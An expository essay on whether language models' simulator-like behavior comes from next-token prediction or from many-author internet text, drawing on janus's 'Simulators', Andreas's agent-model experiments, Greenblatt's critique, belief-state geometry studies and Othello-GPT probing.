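# Whether simulator-like behavior of language models comes from next-token prediction or from internet text

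## The claim that predicting text makes a model simulate its authors

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. It writes by repeatedly choosing a next word and adding it to the text. Models trained on large amounts of internet text tend to continue a passage in the manner of its apparent author, and to change manner when the passage changes. Researchers often call this simulation. Some attribute it to training on prediction, and others to the training text, which comes from millions of people with different beliefs and skills.

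The likely continuation of the question "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" depends on the text before it. After a page from a paediatrician's advice column, a likely continuation is a calm no that mentions clinical trials. After several paragraphs about what food companies hide from parents, a likely continuation is an angry yes. After the opening of a novel, a character may change the subject without answering.

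Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans measured something close to this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) reports that about 38% of the model's answers were truthful when the prompt opened with a generic list of questions and answers. The figure rose to 58% when the opening attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the opening contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. None of the openings gave facts about the test questions. The professor's opening stated that the answerer wanted to be truthful, so the model did not have to infer this from style alone.

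### Tokens, pretraining and base models

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. The sentence "The patient has a fever" then gives the model four predictions to make: "patient" after "The", "has" after "The patient", and so on to "fever". For each prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave "fever" a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; if it gave "fever" one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly.

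This is next-token prediction, also called the autoregressive objective. The long first phase of training, called pretraining, consists of this task. During pretraining, the model gets no label identifying the author of a page unless the page itself includes one. The model also does not act during pretraining. The program only compares the model's probabilities with existing text, and the model produces no text whose consequences anyone scores.

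Pretraining produces a base model, which developers rarely release as a public chatbot. They first put it through post-training, which includes both fine-tuning on user-assistant dialogues and reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high score. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training mostly refines one character, the assistant, out of the many that the base model can already produce.

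Base models are better evidence than chatbots about where simulation comes from, because a chatbot's behavior mixes the effects of post-training with those of next-token prediction on internet text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open-weight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on dialogues that included Reddit threads and conversations with chatbots. For the base models, human turns were about as predictable as the models' own samples. For the instruction-tuned versions, human turns were much less predictable than the models' own samples, which were highly predictable.

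### Prediction as the cause

The best-known statement of the objective-based account is *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by janus, the pseudonym of a researcher then at Conjecture, an AI safety company. *Simulators* defines a simulator as any model trained with predictive loss on a self-supervised dataset, "invariant to architecture or data type". In a self-supervised dataset, the correct answers come from the data itself, as the next token comes from the text. The definition doesn't mention authors, and it covers models trained on code, pixels or records of games as well as prose.

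The argument for calling a language model a simulator starts from the training loss. A predictor's average loss is lowest when the probabilities it assigns are the true ones, so a model with the lowest possible loss has recovered the rule by which contexts in the training data led to their continuations. janus compares that rule to a law of physics. An enormous table of frequencies with a row for every context could express the rule, but if the data contain regularities, a much shorter description exists, and training pushes the model towards it. Once a model has learned the rule, anyone can run it forward by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it to the context. If the model has learned the rule exactly, its output is statistically indistinguishable from the data.

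janus then separates the rule from the things that evolve under it, which the essay calls simulacra. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a pattern known as a glider crawls across the grid, though the rules themselves go nowhere. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course, although those laws moved the pen. On this view the trained network is the law, while the paediatrician and the grandmother are configurations that the text sets up and the law carries forward.

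This view helps explain several odd behaviors of base models. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander retells a case from janus in which a user asked a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. A poor answer was a plausible continuation of the first prompt. Because the predictor is separate from its characters, it can also produce characters with opposed aims, and characters far less competent than itself, such as a bad chess player whose moves take skill to predict.

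*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) condenses the account into a "simulator hypothesis", which says that a model trained to predict text will simulate the causal processes behind the text if training optimizes it strongly enough. That condition matters because a nearly perfect predictor can be a poor simulator, as *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, a February 2023 critique, shows. A model could give 1% probability at every step to a special token that never occurs in the data, and repeat that token forever once it has appeared. This would increase the prediction loss by only about 0.01 per token. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens would contain the special token with probability 0.99996, and everything after its first appearance would be unlike anything an author wrote.

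The same critique objects to the idea that a model runs one simulated person. Its example is a prompt with a New York dateline, reporting that the politician John McCain was seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The critic roughly estimated from samples that a model called code-davinci-002 assigned a 90% probability to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The model presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers was responsible, or in which year, so its prediction averages over all the possibilities. A commenter replied that they had always understood simulation as a spread of possible sources that narrows as the text grows, and the critic agreed that janus had meant the same. That reading also fits the mathematics better, so "simulating an author" here means predicting from such a spread.

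janus ends the technical part of the essay with open questions, and two of them go to the heart of the matter. One is what happens if the training data cover only some of the possible conditions. Many different rules may then fit the data equally well and part ways elsewhere. Suppose that every page about sugar in the training set came from a doctor. A model that had learned "answer as the writer of this page would" and a model that had learned "answer as a doctor would" would pay the same loss on those pages, and nothing in the objective would favor one over the other. They would differ only when somebody showed them the conspiracy page.

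The other question is whether a predictor trained only on samples from a single agent optimized to maximize a reward would become that agent, or would still differ because of how it was trained. Suppose the data are the games of one strong chess program. A perfect predictor would play the program's moves, so the two would be hard to tell apart in familiar positions. But the predictor was trained only to match moves, not to win, and it might behave differently in positions the program never reached. janus leaves this question open. By raising both questions, janus concedes that the result depends on the data as well as the objective.

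### The corpus as the cause

Beth Barnes made this point in a critical post, *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. She argued that asking what exactly is in the training data matters more than reasoning from a general idea of simulating the world. If someone prompts a model for the output of a very expensive experiment that nobody has run, the best prediction is whatever a person would have made up if such a text had ended up in the training data, regardless of the experiment's real outcome.

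In her other example, a model is given only the title of a blog post and a question about its contents, and it describes contents that the prompt doesn't include. Barnes suspects that this happens partly because web pages often enter the training set with sections missing, either because the text was in an image or because processing removed it, while discussion of those sections remains. If she is right, the model has learned to reproduce defects in its training data as well as to imitate people.

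Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the fullest statement of the data-based account. He claims that when language models predict the next word, they sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent that produced the context, or of agents mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations then affect what the model predicts, much as a writer's intentions affect what they write. He expects this because of how text is produced. People in a population have various beliefs and desires, each person forms an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces an utterance. The corpus keeps only the utterances. It presumably contains very little text by people who believe rutabagas are sentient, so someone who has read "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is" can predict the rest only by working out what else such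 a person is likely to believe.

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article was a list of ten propositions by a single author, with no byline. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, 31% of the articles the network generated were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type, while 36% could only have come from an O-type. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, recovered the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type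 articles, 89% of its output was A-type. The probe result supports his claim that models infer properties of the author, and changing the starting state gave evidence that these inferences affect the generated text, although only for a very simple kind of author.

The network in this experiment trained on next-token prediction throughout, so the experiment cannot show that the data alone were responsible, but it does show what the data must supply. If every author had been an A-type, there would have been no author type for the network to infer, and knowledge of the author could not have lowered its loss. If Andreas had shuffled the propositions of all the articles together, the corpus would have held the same variety of opinion, but the start of an article would have revealed nothing about the rest. The data-based account therefore needs both many authors who differ and documents that stay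 with one author long enough for a model to infer what that author is like. Andreas observes that web text is mostly like this, incoherent as a whole but mostly coherent within a document.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from single authors to groups. If truthful writers share features of style and content that untruthful writers lack, a model can learn a truthful persona and use it to decide how to answer questions on topics it has seen little text about. Joshi, Rando and colleagues too emphasize the structure of the pretraining data.

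The two accounts overlap. Andreas describes inference that happens while a model predicts the next word, and janus describes a rule learned from a particular body of text. One reply to Barnes defends the simulator frame because it accounts for the tokens coming from many agents, whereas older work on imitation learning copied one. Kang and colleagues combine the two causes, saying that representations of a speaker's state emerge from next-token prediction over a corpus with many distinct authors. The remaining disagreement is about what would happen if either the objective or the data changed. If simulator-like behavior comes from prediction, models of pixels or game records should show the same kind of behavior as models of prose. If it comes from having many authors in the data, changing the objective might do little to weaken it as long as those authors remain.

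### World, source and agent

Part of the difficulty is that writers on this subject use evidence for three different abilities as if it were evidence for one.

A model may represent the state of the world that a text describes. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas trained a probe on the activations of models processing laboratory instructions and text adventures. The probe could identify the state of objects in the text, such as whether a beaker was full, with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited the representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the models stopped generating instructions to pour it out. The models could do all this without representing who wrote the instructions. Researchers have found similar evidence that models trained on chess and Othello games represent the positions of the pieces. Li and her colleagues used BART and T5, which were pretrained to restore damaged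 text, so next-token prediction was at most part of those models' training.

A model may also infer the source of a sequence, meaning whatever produced it, which need not be a person. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic sequences, each from a newly generated artificial language. Each language was a small program that emitted one symbol at a time, so the data reflected no beliefs or aims. No language appeared twice, so memorizing one didn't help. To predict the next symbol, the model had to infer the language from the symbols so far, and its predictions should improve as the sequence grows longer.

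Persona simulation is the narrower case in which the source is an agent and the model continues the text as that agent would. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he is secretly pursuing himself. The model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. This requires some grasp of what each of them wants, what Linda does not know, and what kind of author would tell such a story. Andreas opens his paper with similar samples, including a physicist who correctly predicts how a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum and a novice who gets it wrong. Those samples came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so they illustrate the ability but do not show that pretraining alone produced it.

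Evidence that a model has one of these abilities does not show that it has the next. A model could track beakers perfectly but write about them all in the same voice, or identify artificial languages even if nothing in its training data came from an agent with desires. The simulator hypothesis, read literally, covers all three abilities, since beakers, symbol generators and jealous colleagues can all be causes of sequences. Andreas's thesis is about agents, and he uses the laboratory study because a belief about the world is one part of an agent's state.

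### Changing one cause at a time

The natural test is to vary the objective and the data separately, which gives four combinations. The table states each account in a strong form, in which the cause it proposes explains nearly all of the simulator-like behavior. Few people would accept either strong form, but their different predictions show which combinations to examine.

| | Data from many different agents | Data from one agent, or from no agents |
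|---|---|---|
| **Next-token prediction** | Both accounts: persona simulation | Objective-based: the model infers and continues whatever source there is. Data-based: no personas, because the data contain no variety of agents |
| **Another objective** | Objective-based: little or no simulation. Data-based: the model still represents authors, and can imitate them if it can generate text | Both accounts: no persona simulation |

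Ordinary base models are in the top left, where the accounts agree, so we cannot decide between the accounts by observing these models. The bottom right is useful mainly as a control. The other two combinations are informative, but each has a complication.

In the top right, the heading covers two different situations. The artificial languages have no agents in them but come from an unlimited supply of distinct sources, which the model has to tell apart. This is good evidence that prediction leads to source inference without human authors. It doesn't show that prediction is enough by itself, because the researchers supplied the variety by drawing a new language for every sequence. Data from one unchanging source would be a harsher test. If that source were a single optimizing agent, the test would address the question that janus left open. A comment on *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a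 frame* reaches much the same conclusion on theoretical grounds: predicting text has no interesting structure by default, and a model acquires some by imitating a training distribution that has it.

In the bottom left, much depends on how different the other objective is from next-token prediction. A masked language model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. It is still trained with a predictive loss on self-supervised data, so it fits janus's definition of a simulator. If such a model represents authors, that is evidence against crediting next-token prediction in particular, but not against the broader claim about prediction. Reinforcement learning is substantially different, since it scores outputs by the reward they bring. But developers normally apply it to language models that are already pretrained, so any personas found afterwards may be left over from pretraining.

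Even a complete set of results would not yield a percentage for each cause if both turn out to be necessary. Score a model from 0 to 100 on how well it switches between authors, and suppose that it scores 100 with both next-token prediction and diverse data, and 0 if either is missing. Then the credit depends on the order in which one adds them:

- Add prediction, then diverse data: 0, then 0, then 100, so the data get all 100 points.
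- Add diverse data, then prediction: 0, then 0, then 100, so prediction gets all 100 points.

Averaging the two orders gives each cause 50 points. It would do the same for any two necessary causes, such as oxygen and a spark in a fire, so the result doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. We can get a definite answer only by holding one cause at a stated level and varying the other. We could measure how the score changes under next-token prediction as the number of authors rises from one to a thousand, or how it changes on the same web text when masked prediction replaces next-token prediction. If the masked model scored 60, the change of objective would have lowered the score by 40 points on that text, and next-token prediction would no longer count as necessary.

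## What the mathematics of prediction implies about inferring a source

One can work out mathematically, without training a model, what happens when the training objective stays fixed and the data change. Neither the objective nor the data alone fully explains simulator-like behavior. Minimizing the prediction loss rewards a model for inferring who or what produced a text, but the data determine the size of that reward, which can be zero.

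### The loss and its minimum

With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a token comes out in bits, and a token that got a probability of one half costs 1 bit. Cross-entropy loss is the average of this cost over text from the true distribution. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, split it into two parts:

average loss = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the data

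The entropy is the randomness of the text itself, and no predictor can have an average loss below it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. If a word appears half the time and the model gives it a 90% probability, the loss is 0.15 bits when the word appears and 3.32 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 1.74 bits. A forecast of 50% would have an average loss of 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.74 bits.

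Divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The true distribution is therefore the only minimum, which *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) calls a well-known fact. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the best possible prediction at each point is the true probability of the next token given everything before it. (A model that fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides has a minimum of the same kind, with a different context.)

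### Two authors and one word

Now suppose that the text could have come from several sources, and call the source z. The rules of probability give

p(next token given the context) = the sum, over all sources z, of p(z given the context) × p(next token given z and the context)

The first factor is the probability of each source given the text so far. The second is the probability that the source writes the token next. After each new token, the first factor is updated by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each source's probability by the probability that source gave the token, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

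Suppose each document is written by one of two equally common authors, A and B. A spells "colour" with a "u" 90% of the time, and B does so 10% of the time. Otherwise they write "color". The first time the word comes up, "colour" has a probability of 0.5, and either spelling gives a loss of 1 bit. If the spelling is "colour", the probability that the author is A rises to 0.9, and the probability that the next spelling is also "colour" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected loss on that next spelling is about 0.68 bits. A second "colour" would raise the probability of A to about 0.99.

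If A wrote everything, "colour" would have a probability of 0.9 from the start and the expected loss would be 0.47 bits at every occurrence. The objective is the same as before, but there is no author to infer. Inference also doesn't help if a new coin flip chooses between the two authors for every word. The loss then stays at 1 bit, because each spelling is independent of the others.

The mixture formula is an identity about probabilities and doesn't specify how a network computes them. For these two authors, a network can compute them just by tracking how many more times "colour" has appeared than "color". Such a network could equally be called a spelling counter or an author detector, because the count and the probability of A determine each other.

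Inferring an author differs from learning correlations between spellings once the author leaves more than one kind of trace. Suppose author A prefers the British spelling of 100 words. A network could learn how each word's spelling predicts each other word's, which makes 4,950 pairs. Or it could learn a single quantity that every spelling updates and every prediction uses. The second requires storing far less, so a network of limited size is plausibly more likely to learn it, though this doesn't follow from the loss.

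### What it costs not to know the author

Compare two ideal predictors, one that must infer the author and one that can read the byline.

| Occurrence of the word | Expected loss without the byline (bits) | With the byline (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Second | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| All later ones together | | | 0.14 |

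As the document gets longer, the sum of the differences approaches 1 bit but never exceeds it. This sum is the mutual information between the text and its author, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the author are removed by reading the text. Pan and colleagues state the general result, and *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) gives the version for a single prediction, where the difference equals the information that the next token adds about the source. Reading cannot remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with, so the sum is at most the entropy of the author variable. That limit is 1 bit for two equally common authors and about 20 bits for a million, or 0.02 bits per token in a document of 1,000 tokens.

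Authorship can matter to the loss even though this bound is small, because the bound covers only the extra loss that remains after ideal inference. A predictor that ignored the earlier spellings and always gave "colour" a probability of 50% would incur 0.53 bits more loss than the byline reader at each occurrence, so its total excess would grow without limit. After 100 occurrences the excess would be 53 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for the predictor that infers the author. The pressure to infer comes from this gap, which grows with the length of documents and the differences between authors, and is zero when there is only one author.

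The source z does not have to be a person. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proves that a weighted mixture of candidate sources comes to predict as the true source would, if the true source is among the candidates. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) analyzes sequences of biased coin flips, where the loss at each position depends on the number of coins in the training data.

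### Belief states

An author's identity stays fixed through a document, but other hidden facts, such as the topic or a speaker's mood, can change as the text goes on. The simplest source with changing hidden facts is a hidden Markov model. It has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state or stays put, with fixed probabilities. A predictor that sees only the tokens does best by keeping a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updating it by Bayes' rule as tokens arrive.

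Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that endlessly repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who starts in the middle has to work out the position in the pattern. If the first two digits are 01, they must be the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, so a random digit comes next, followed by a 0. If the first two digits are 10, there are two equally likely positions. After either 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 following 01, and has a three-quarters probability of being 1 following 10. A predictor that treated 01 and 10 alike would predict the next digit just as well, but would do worse on the one after it. This is why training on the next token alone can reward a model for keeping information about tokens further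 ahead.

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state, and it emits the letter matched to its state 85% of the time. A reader with no prior information about the state would give the first state a probability of 0.85 after seeing one A. A second A would raise that to 0.97, while a B in its place would lower it to 0.36 and give the second state 0.59. The reader's probabilities for the three states, called the belief state, add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

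The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, to predict the next letter. The training data did not include the hidden states. At each position, the transformer's last layer holds 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to fit a fixed linear map from those numbers to an ideal observer's three probabilities. When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared.

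A regression from 64 numbers to 3 has a lot of freedom, but three results show that it was not producing the fractal from arbitrary activations. The fractal was absent early in training and emerged gradually as the loss fell. A map fitted on 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers assigned the same belief states to the wrong sequences, the regression placed every point near the center of the triangle.

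A second experiment tested whether the network represented more than its next prediction. It used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of this process's 36 belief states imply the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented the belief states well, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

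These systems are tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues showed that the activations contain belief states, but they say they did not test whether the network updates them by anything like Bayes' rule. The linear form of the representation is also an empirical finding, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

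The experiments also don't test how a network infers a persona, because each network learned from only one process. It had to track a changing state but never had to tell one source from another. The researchers extend the idea to people only in theory. They suggest treating each user in the training data as a separate process that never turns into another, so that a model has to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies a setting slightly closer to a conversation, in which a transformer is trained on two processes that respond to each other's output. A linear map recovered the belief state for each process almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

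### How attention approximates the updates

Bayes' rule works through a text in order, because each new belief state depends on the one before. Within a layer, a transformer's attention mechanism instead takes in all earlier tokens at once and adds up a weighted contribution from each. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this mismatch.

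They found that attention starts from the long-run average probabilities and adds a separate correction for every token, as if that token were the only one in the text. Each step back shrinks the correction by a factor of 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. In a version of Mess3 where x = 0.15 and each state emits its matching letter 60% of the time, these sums give the first state a probability of 0.83 after three As in a row, while Bayes' rule gives 0.79. After a long run of As, the figures are 0.93 and 0.82. The sums overshoot because each correction ignores the evidence from the other tokens. The activations just after attention therefore formed a fractal of the wrong shape, and the next part of the layer, which processes each position by itself, changed it into nearly the right one.

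When x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative. The process then changes state so often that an A one step ago is evidence against the process being in the first state now. Attention weights cannot be negative, and a transformer with a single attention head (one such weighted sum per layer) learned an incomplete version of the fractal and predicted worse. A transformer with two heads, whose contributions pointed in opposite directions, succeeded. Both had the same objective and data, so how close a network gets to ideal inference also depends on its architecture.

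### Belief states in text and in large models

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested the idea on text closer to English. He had a language model write 400,000 short documents and pushed its activations at every token in one of eight unrelated directions. A hidden variable, whose eight values were arranged in a ring, chose the direction. It kept the same value for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of the two neighboring values. The resulting text looks ordinary, and the pushes shift word choice only slightly. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents.

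An ideal observer who knew the writing model and the rules of the ring could identify the current value 76% of the time. A linear readout from the new model's activations identified it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The readout's fit to the ideal observer's full belief state was moderate (R² = 0.49), well below the near-perfect fits on toy processes. The lower figure may be more realistic, since each token carried little evidence and the model also had to learn the rest of English.

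Jerpelea also trained a second model on documents in which the variable could jump from any value to any other, keeping the objective, the eight directions and the average stay the same. This model tracked the variable on the ring documents almost as well (R² = 0.41), but only the first model represented the eight values in ring order. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted the first model best but ranked near the middle for the second. Tracking the variable helped both models predict, and the data determined what they learned about its structure.

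Large models show a similar ability with sources they have probably never seen. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Although the researchers trained no model on these sequences, linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations, with peak R² from 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the represented belief state with another one moved the model's prediction toward what the new state implied. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

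The models' predictions were less impressive. They kept improving over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, but even after that, Qwen3.5-9B typically did only as well as a predictor that remembers the last three to five letters, although its activations held enough information to do better. Balcells and colleagues had also selected processes that the models could predict well, and they acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some other feature from which the belief states happen to be recoverable.

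The letter sequences had no human author, so they support the broad reading of the objective-based account, that these models infer sources in general and human authors are one case. But the models' ability to adapt to a new source within a context may come from the enormous variety of their pretraining text. A model trained on only one author might not have learned to adapt this way.

### Predicting text and generating it

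Ryan Greenblatt's *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* accepts most of this mathematics but objects to the word "simulator". Its point that a prediction is a spread over possible authors restates the mixture formula. For example, before the first spelling appears, the ideal predictor gives "colour" a probability of 50%, which is not how either author writes.

If the ideal predictor writes long documents by sampling from its own probabilities, nearly every one will look like the work of A or of B rather than a blend. If it writes "colour" first, that word becomes part of the context and makes A the likely author. The second spelling then matches the first 82% of the time, as in real documents. No step in this process selects an author. This is the narrowing of possible sources that the commenter on Greenblatt's post meant. Greenblatt still objected that people usually mean something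 else by "simulation".

His second objection concerns the "ideal" in "ideal predictor", and it rests on the model that assigns 1% probability to a special token that never occurs in the data. That model predicts almost perfectly, but nearly every long text it writes contains the token. Once the token appears, the model could write anything without increasing its loss, because no training document contains the token.

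The example works because divergence is asymmetric. Training averages over real text, not the model's own text, and penalizes the model for giving real text too little probability. If the average were taken over the model's text instead, the divergence for Greenblatt's model would be infinite, because the model regularly produces sequences that have zero probability in the data.

A second example needs no artificial token. Suppose the first 30 tokens of every document are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which are random. A hash is easy to compute from a text, but recovering the text from the hash is practically impossible. Whoever produced the documents wrote the text first and then computed the hash. A next-token predictor has to write the hash first, and then it cannot find a text that matches. It can easily check whether the two match, though, and a mismatch would mean that it was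 reading its own output. After a mismatch, it could behave in any way without changing its loss on real documents. The true conditional distribution exists and would minimize the loss, but no feasible network can compute it.

Greenblatt notes that a predictor with perfect loss would not have these problems, since its samples would have exactly the distribution of the data. He adds that every model anyone will care about is imperfect. As practical evidence, he cites the repetitive loops that language models of early 2023 often fell into, though he is not sure he is interpreting them correctly. Both constructions show what kinds of models are compatible with low loss, but he doesn't claim that training ever produces them.

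In replies to the post, Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the series *Conditioning Predictive Models*, largely agreed and said the series used "predictor" for such reasons. Lawrence Chan defended the older word, "simulator", on one point. He said it keeps the model separate from its characters, whereas "predictor" leads to confused questions, such as whether GPT is an agent that wants to minimize its loss.

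Charlie Steiner suggested treating the text as the state of a system and the model as the rule by which the state changes. Greenblatt answered that this has no interesting structure, because any random process fits the description if the state includes its whole history. Steiner mostly agreed, and added that for simulacra to mean anything, they must consist of features inferred from the text. Belief states come close to supplying the missing structure. If two very different pages lead to the same belief state, an ideal predictor makes the same predictions about what follows each, so the belief state can replace the page.

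### Finite models and unfamiliar prompts

A real network has limited size and training, so it tends to learn the regularities that most reduce its average loss. Suppose that recognizing one author would save 500 bits on each of her documents, but she wrote only one document in a million. Averaged over the corpus, the saving is 0.0005 bits per document. A regularity that saves one bit in every document reduces the average loss 2,000 times as much. Pan and colleagues found this pattern for facts. Models of a given size learned frequent facts but failed on those below a certain frequency, and this threshold was lower for larger models. The same reasoning suggests that models learn common types of writer before rare individuals, although the experiments did not involve authors.

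Unfamiliar prompts are a harder case, since more training on the same data need not help. Suppose a document alternates strictly between "colour" and "color" for twenty occurrences. A and B each have about a one in 29 billion chance of writing this exact sequence. The mixture formula still gives a definite answer. Ten of each spelling leave the authors equally likely, so the two spellings are equally likely to come next. A trained network might continue the alternation instead, as most human readers would, and its average loss on real documents would hardly change. The formula has no answer for a context that neither author could produce, because it would divide zero by zero.

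A user who writes an odd prompt is often in one of these two positions. Greenblatt argues that when the objective doesn't determine a model's behavior, predicting that behavior requires considering the architecture and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. He doubts that reasoning from first principles will achieve much, and he trusts rough models built from observation more.

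## What models trained on game records represent about boards and players

A record of a board game is a list of moves, and a model can train on millions of these lists by next-token prediction without seeing any prose. Researchers can work out the exact position after every move and compare it with what the model represents. Some collections also list the players' ratings, which are not part of the moves, so researchers can test separately whether a model represents the board and whether it represents the players.

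### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing a disc, which must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. The model, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers, each of which holds 512 numbers for every move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the other four squares are full from the start). The training data includes no statement that the squares form a grid or that discs change color.

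The researchers trained one copy of the model on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games between human players. In games not seen during training, the synthetic copy's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship copy's was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy on random games, none of which began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

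The researchers then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Probes that were small neural networks had an error rate of 1.7% on the copy trained on synthetic games and 9.4% on the copy trained on championship games, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

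A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the synthetic copy's activations until the probe's output changed for a single square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position (illegal moves included or legal moves left out), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that legal play can never reach, so the model could not have been recalling what followed those positions in its training games.

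Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. Those probes labeled each disc black or white, but play in Othello depends on whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's side, the best accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. Editing also became simpler, because adding one direction to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors per position, or to erase a disc, with 0.02.

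"Mine" in this model means the side whose turn it is. It switches between Black and White after every move, so it represents a role in the rules rather than a particular player.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models of different sizes and architectures: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each came in two versions, one with earlier language pretraining and one without. All of them learned Othello by predicting the next move, including BART and T5, which originally learned language by restoring damaged text. After training on the full synthetic set, all 14 versions predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The result therefore holds across architectures, but the experiment did not test other training objectives for learning the game.

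Earlier training on text often made models worse at predicting legal moves. On the championship games, GPT-2 predicted illegal moves 13.6% of the time with text training and 5.6% without it, though T5 and Mistral did slightly better with text training.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' representations without board probes, by fitting a map from one model's activations to another's. They found similarities between 0.69 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, and consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models represent the board. However, when compared, the models had trained on only 20,000 games and still predicted illegal moves in 27% to 38% of synthetic positions. Similar models can share the same mistakes, so the similarity does not show that any of them represents the board correctly.

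### What random games leave out

The synthetic games have no players in the ordinary sense, because the same random procedure generated every move for both sides. Once the board and the side to move are known, the earlier moves don't help predict the next one.

In chess, two players can each advance the king's pawn and then bring out a knight, or bring out the knights first and then advance the pawns. Both orders lead to the same position. If the moves are random, the next-move probabilities are the same too. If people chose the moves, the less common order may be a clue to who is playing, so the likely next move can differ between the two orders.

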